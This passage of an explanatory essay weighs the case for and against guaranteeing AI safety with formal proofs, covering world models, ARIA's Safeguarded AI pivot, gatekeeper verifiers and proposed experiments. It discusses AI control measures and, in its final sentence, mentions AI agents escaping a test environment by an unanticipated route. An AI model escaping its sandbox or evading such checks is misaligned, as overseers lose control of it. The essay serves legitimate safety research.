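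Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), compares the approach with the simulations that structural engineers use to estimate what loads a building or bridge can bear, but observes that supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope for far more than estimates. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to argue for theory, because about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better understanding cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. These figures fit Dickson's comparison just as well, since engineers achieved the lower rate with approximate calculations and safety margins, without proving that no bridge would fall.

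Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the general objection in three ways. First, a world model can represent its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Second, every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people inspect them. Third, an AI system that could carry out a complex plan against humanity would have to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible by the time anyone needs them.

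The reply about inspecting assumptions is the best of these. The reply about AI plans does not account for the fact that a proof of safety has to cover every plan, while a dangerous AI system needs only one that works and may get several attempts.

### Whether people would want the proved system

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy with proofs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy. They would use neural networks to discover useful methods, then have AI rewrite those methods as ordinary code with a proof attached. But they also say that chatbots and machine translators outperform anything people know how to program, so their plan depends on extracting such abilities from a network. Gross and colleagues' proofs also relied on understanding how a network works, but those networks had a single layer.

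Dalrymple and colleagues avoid this problem by verifying the network's outputs rather than the network itself. One of their examples is an AI model that translates programs from the language C into Rust. The specification requires that both programs do the same thing and that the new one have no security holes of certain kinds. A verifier can check a translation without knowing what wrote it. Another example is a medical assistant, whose specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. That is a good description of what a patient wants, but no verifier could check an answer against it. Most of what people ask of a chatbot is closer to the medical example.

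People may also reject a proved system because it is inconvenient. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes data centres that use formally verified components and one-way data links to protect AI models from the most capable governments. Their operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a verified version of the software that encrypts web traffic. Researchers developed it over ten years, but few people use it. Developers would have to rewrite applications written for OpenSSL, the popular unverified alternative, to switch to miTLS.

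Supporters answer that AI is removing the need for so much labor, and recent evidence supports them. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* assumed that the work grows with the square of a program's length and that AI would plausibly speed it up 3 to 10 times over the next few years. On those assumptions, verifying a 100,000-line program would take 200 person-years even with a tenfold speed-up. Claude's proofs for 123 libraries took a few weeks, so that estimate now looks much too high, at least for a property as simple as crash-freedom. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one specialist describes using many AI agents to build a verified system from the application down to the chip, the kind of project that used to take expert teams years. The author doesn't claim that other researchers could do the same.

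Dalrymple and colleagues add that developers can reduce the work needed for each AI system by reusing a specification and its verification tools. The grid's verifier, for instance, needs no new proof when the operator installs a better AI model. But reducing that work won't make a hospital replace software that it is afraid to change.

### What people can prove now

Both sides agree on a lot when the claim is about the software and machines around an AI system. Tegmark and Omohundro list goals that don't require a definition of harm, such as a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues add AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, and hardware that erases its secret keys if someone tampers with it.

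There is practical evidence that such proofs help. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a current project that aims to provide machine-checked guarantees for the software that runs language models for many customers at once. A fault in this software could let an attacker shut the service down or break the separation between customers whose requests share a processor.

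Such a proof can show that one customer's messages never leak into another's replies, but not that the replies are harmless. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an essay that favours using proofs to harden infrastructure, expresses the same reservation. For example, a theorem that only people with valid credentials can read the files remains true when an attacker reads them using a password he tricked an employee into revealing.

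### How Safeguarded AI changed course

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its first director, David Dalrymple, set out to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. He also hoped to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs as the grid's verifier does.

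In November 2025 he cancelled an £18 million award for developing specialised AI. His reason, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), was that the leading AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the abilities he had planned to pay for. Ammann, who later succeeded him when he became the programme's technical advisor, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved the money into tools that help AI agents write proofs and people inspect them, and chose cybersecurity as the first application.

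The change would affect our grid too. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power stations and water systems, which now use internet connections in place of dedicated wires. The firewall would protect the line carrying commands to the batteries, but wouldn't show that the commands were safe. In December 2026 ARIA was inviting proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* page for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build.

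Work on the original question continues on a smaller scale. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active Oxford project on certifying AI agents "in the world", and Ammann wants to extend the tools to energy and transport as the tools improve. ARIA says it still believes in the original vision. But a success in cybersecurity would mainly support the claim that both sides already accept. Ammann also writes that how much AI can help with the proofs depends on how reliable and well aligned it is, so the programme still needs other kinds of safety research.

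### What wider groups of specialists expect

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries. Tegmark, Russell and Bengio helped plan the meeting. The participants judged that the science of building trustworthy AI did not yet cover all the risks, and recommended several layers of protection: assessing risks, building systems carefully, and monitoring them after release. They also distinguished verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). Making proofs easier to produce helps mainly with verification, while the objections about harm concern validation.

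The AI security agenda that Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026 has similarly modest aims for proof. It ranks formal verification ninth, behind both special hardware to protect AI models from theft and a national strategy to deter attacks on AI. Gekker and colleagues call for mechanisms that provably prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system sending out data without permission, but not for a proof that an AI system is safe in general.

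Some researchers think formal methods can do more for AI models themselves. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the abstract of a June keynote at the programming languages conference PLDI, describes ways to certify properties such as writing secure code and avoiding catastrophic conversations. The speaker says these methods give stronger guarantees than benchmarks or hired attackers. If so, they would narrow the gap between a test and a proof without requiring a model of the whole world. Researchers would still have to define a catastrophic conversation, as Wadhwa and colleagues had to define toxic language before bounding its probability.

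### What would change their minds

The two sides could settle part of their argument about specifications with an experiment. Supporters would write a specification for a broad job, such as running a small company's email and payments. Independent attackers would then look for actions that meet the specification but that a panel of ordinary people considers harmful. If skilled attackers spent a year searching and found nothing, critics would have good reason to reconsider. If they found such an action every week, and each one needed a new rule, supporters would have to explain why the list of rules should ever end.

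Evidence about world models is harder to collect. An operator could count how often the grid breaks the 0.1 Hz limit, but one failure in three billion seconds is about one a century, so even ten years without a failure would provide little evidence. Engineers would need a physical reason for the limit, such as the size of the largest generator that can fail. For biology, supporters could publish limits on the toxicity of new molecules before anyone tests them. Critics should be impressed if the limits held and were also tight enough for useful drugs to be approved, since a world model could avoid errors by labeling every molecule "possibly toxic".

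Measurement will partly answer the question of what people want. In one test, CaMeL's restrictions made even the strongest AI models less successful at their tasks. If designers eliminate that loss of performance on ordinary work, critics can no longer argue that proving a system safe makes it a worse product. If the loss remains, companies will have a reason to choose unproved systems unless the law forbids it.

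Supporters also disagree about whether proof is necessary. Tegmark and Omohundro call it the only path, while Dalrymple and colleagues want a mixture of methods and accept that making AI models understandable might provide similar guarantees. An equally strong guarantee from another method would refute the "only path" claim. People who think testing and monitoring are enough should change their minds if tested systems keep failing in ways that a proof would have ruled out. The agents' escape from OpenAI's test environment doesn't count as such a failure, because a proof based on the testers' understanding would not have ruled out the route the agents used.
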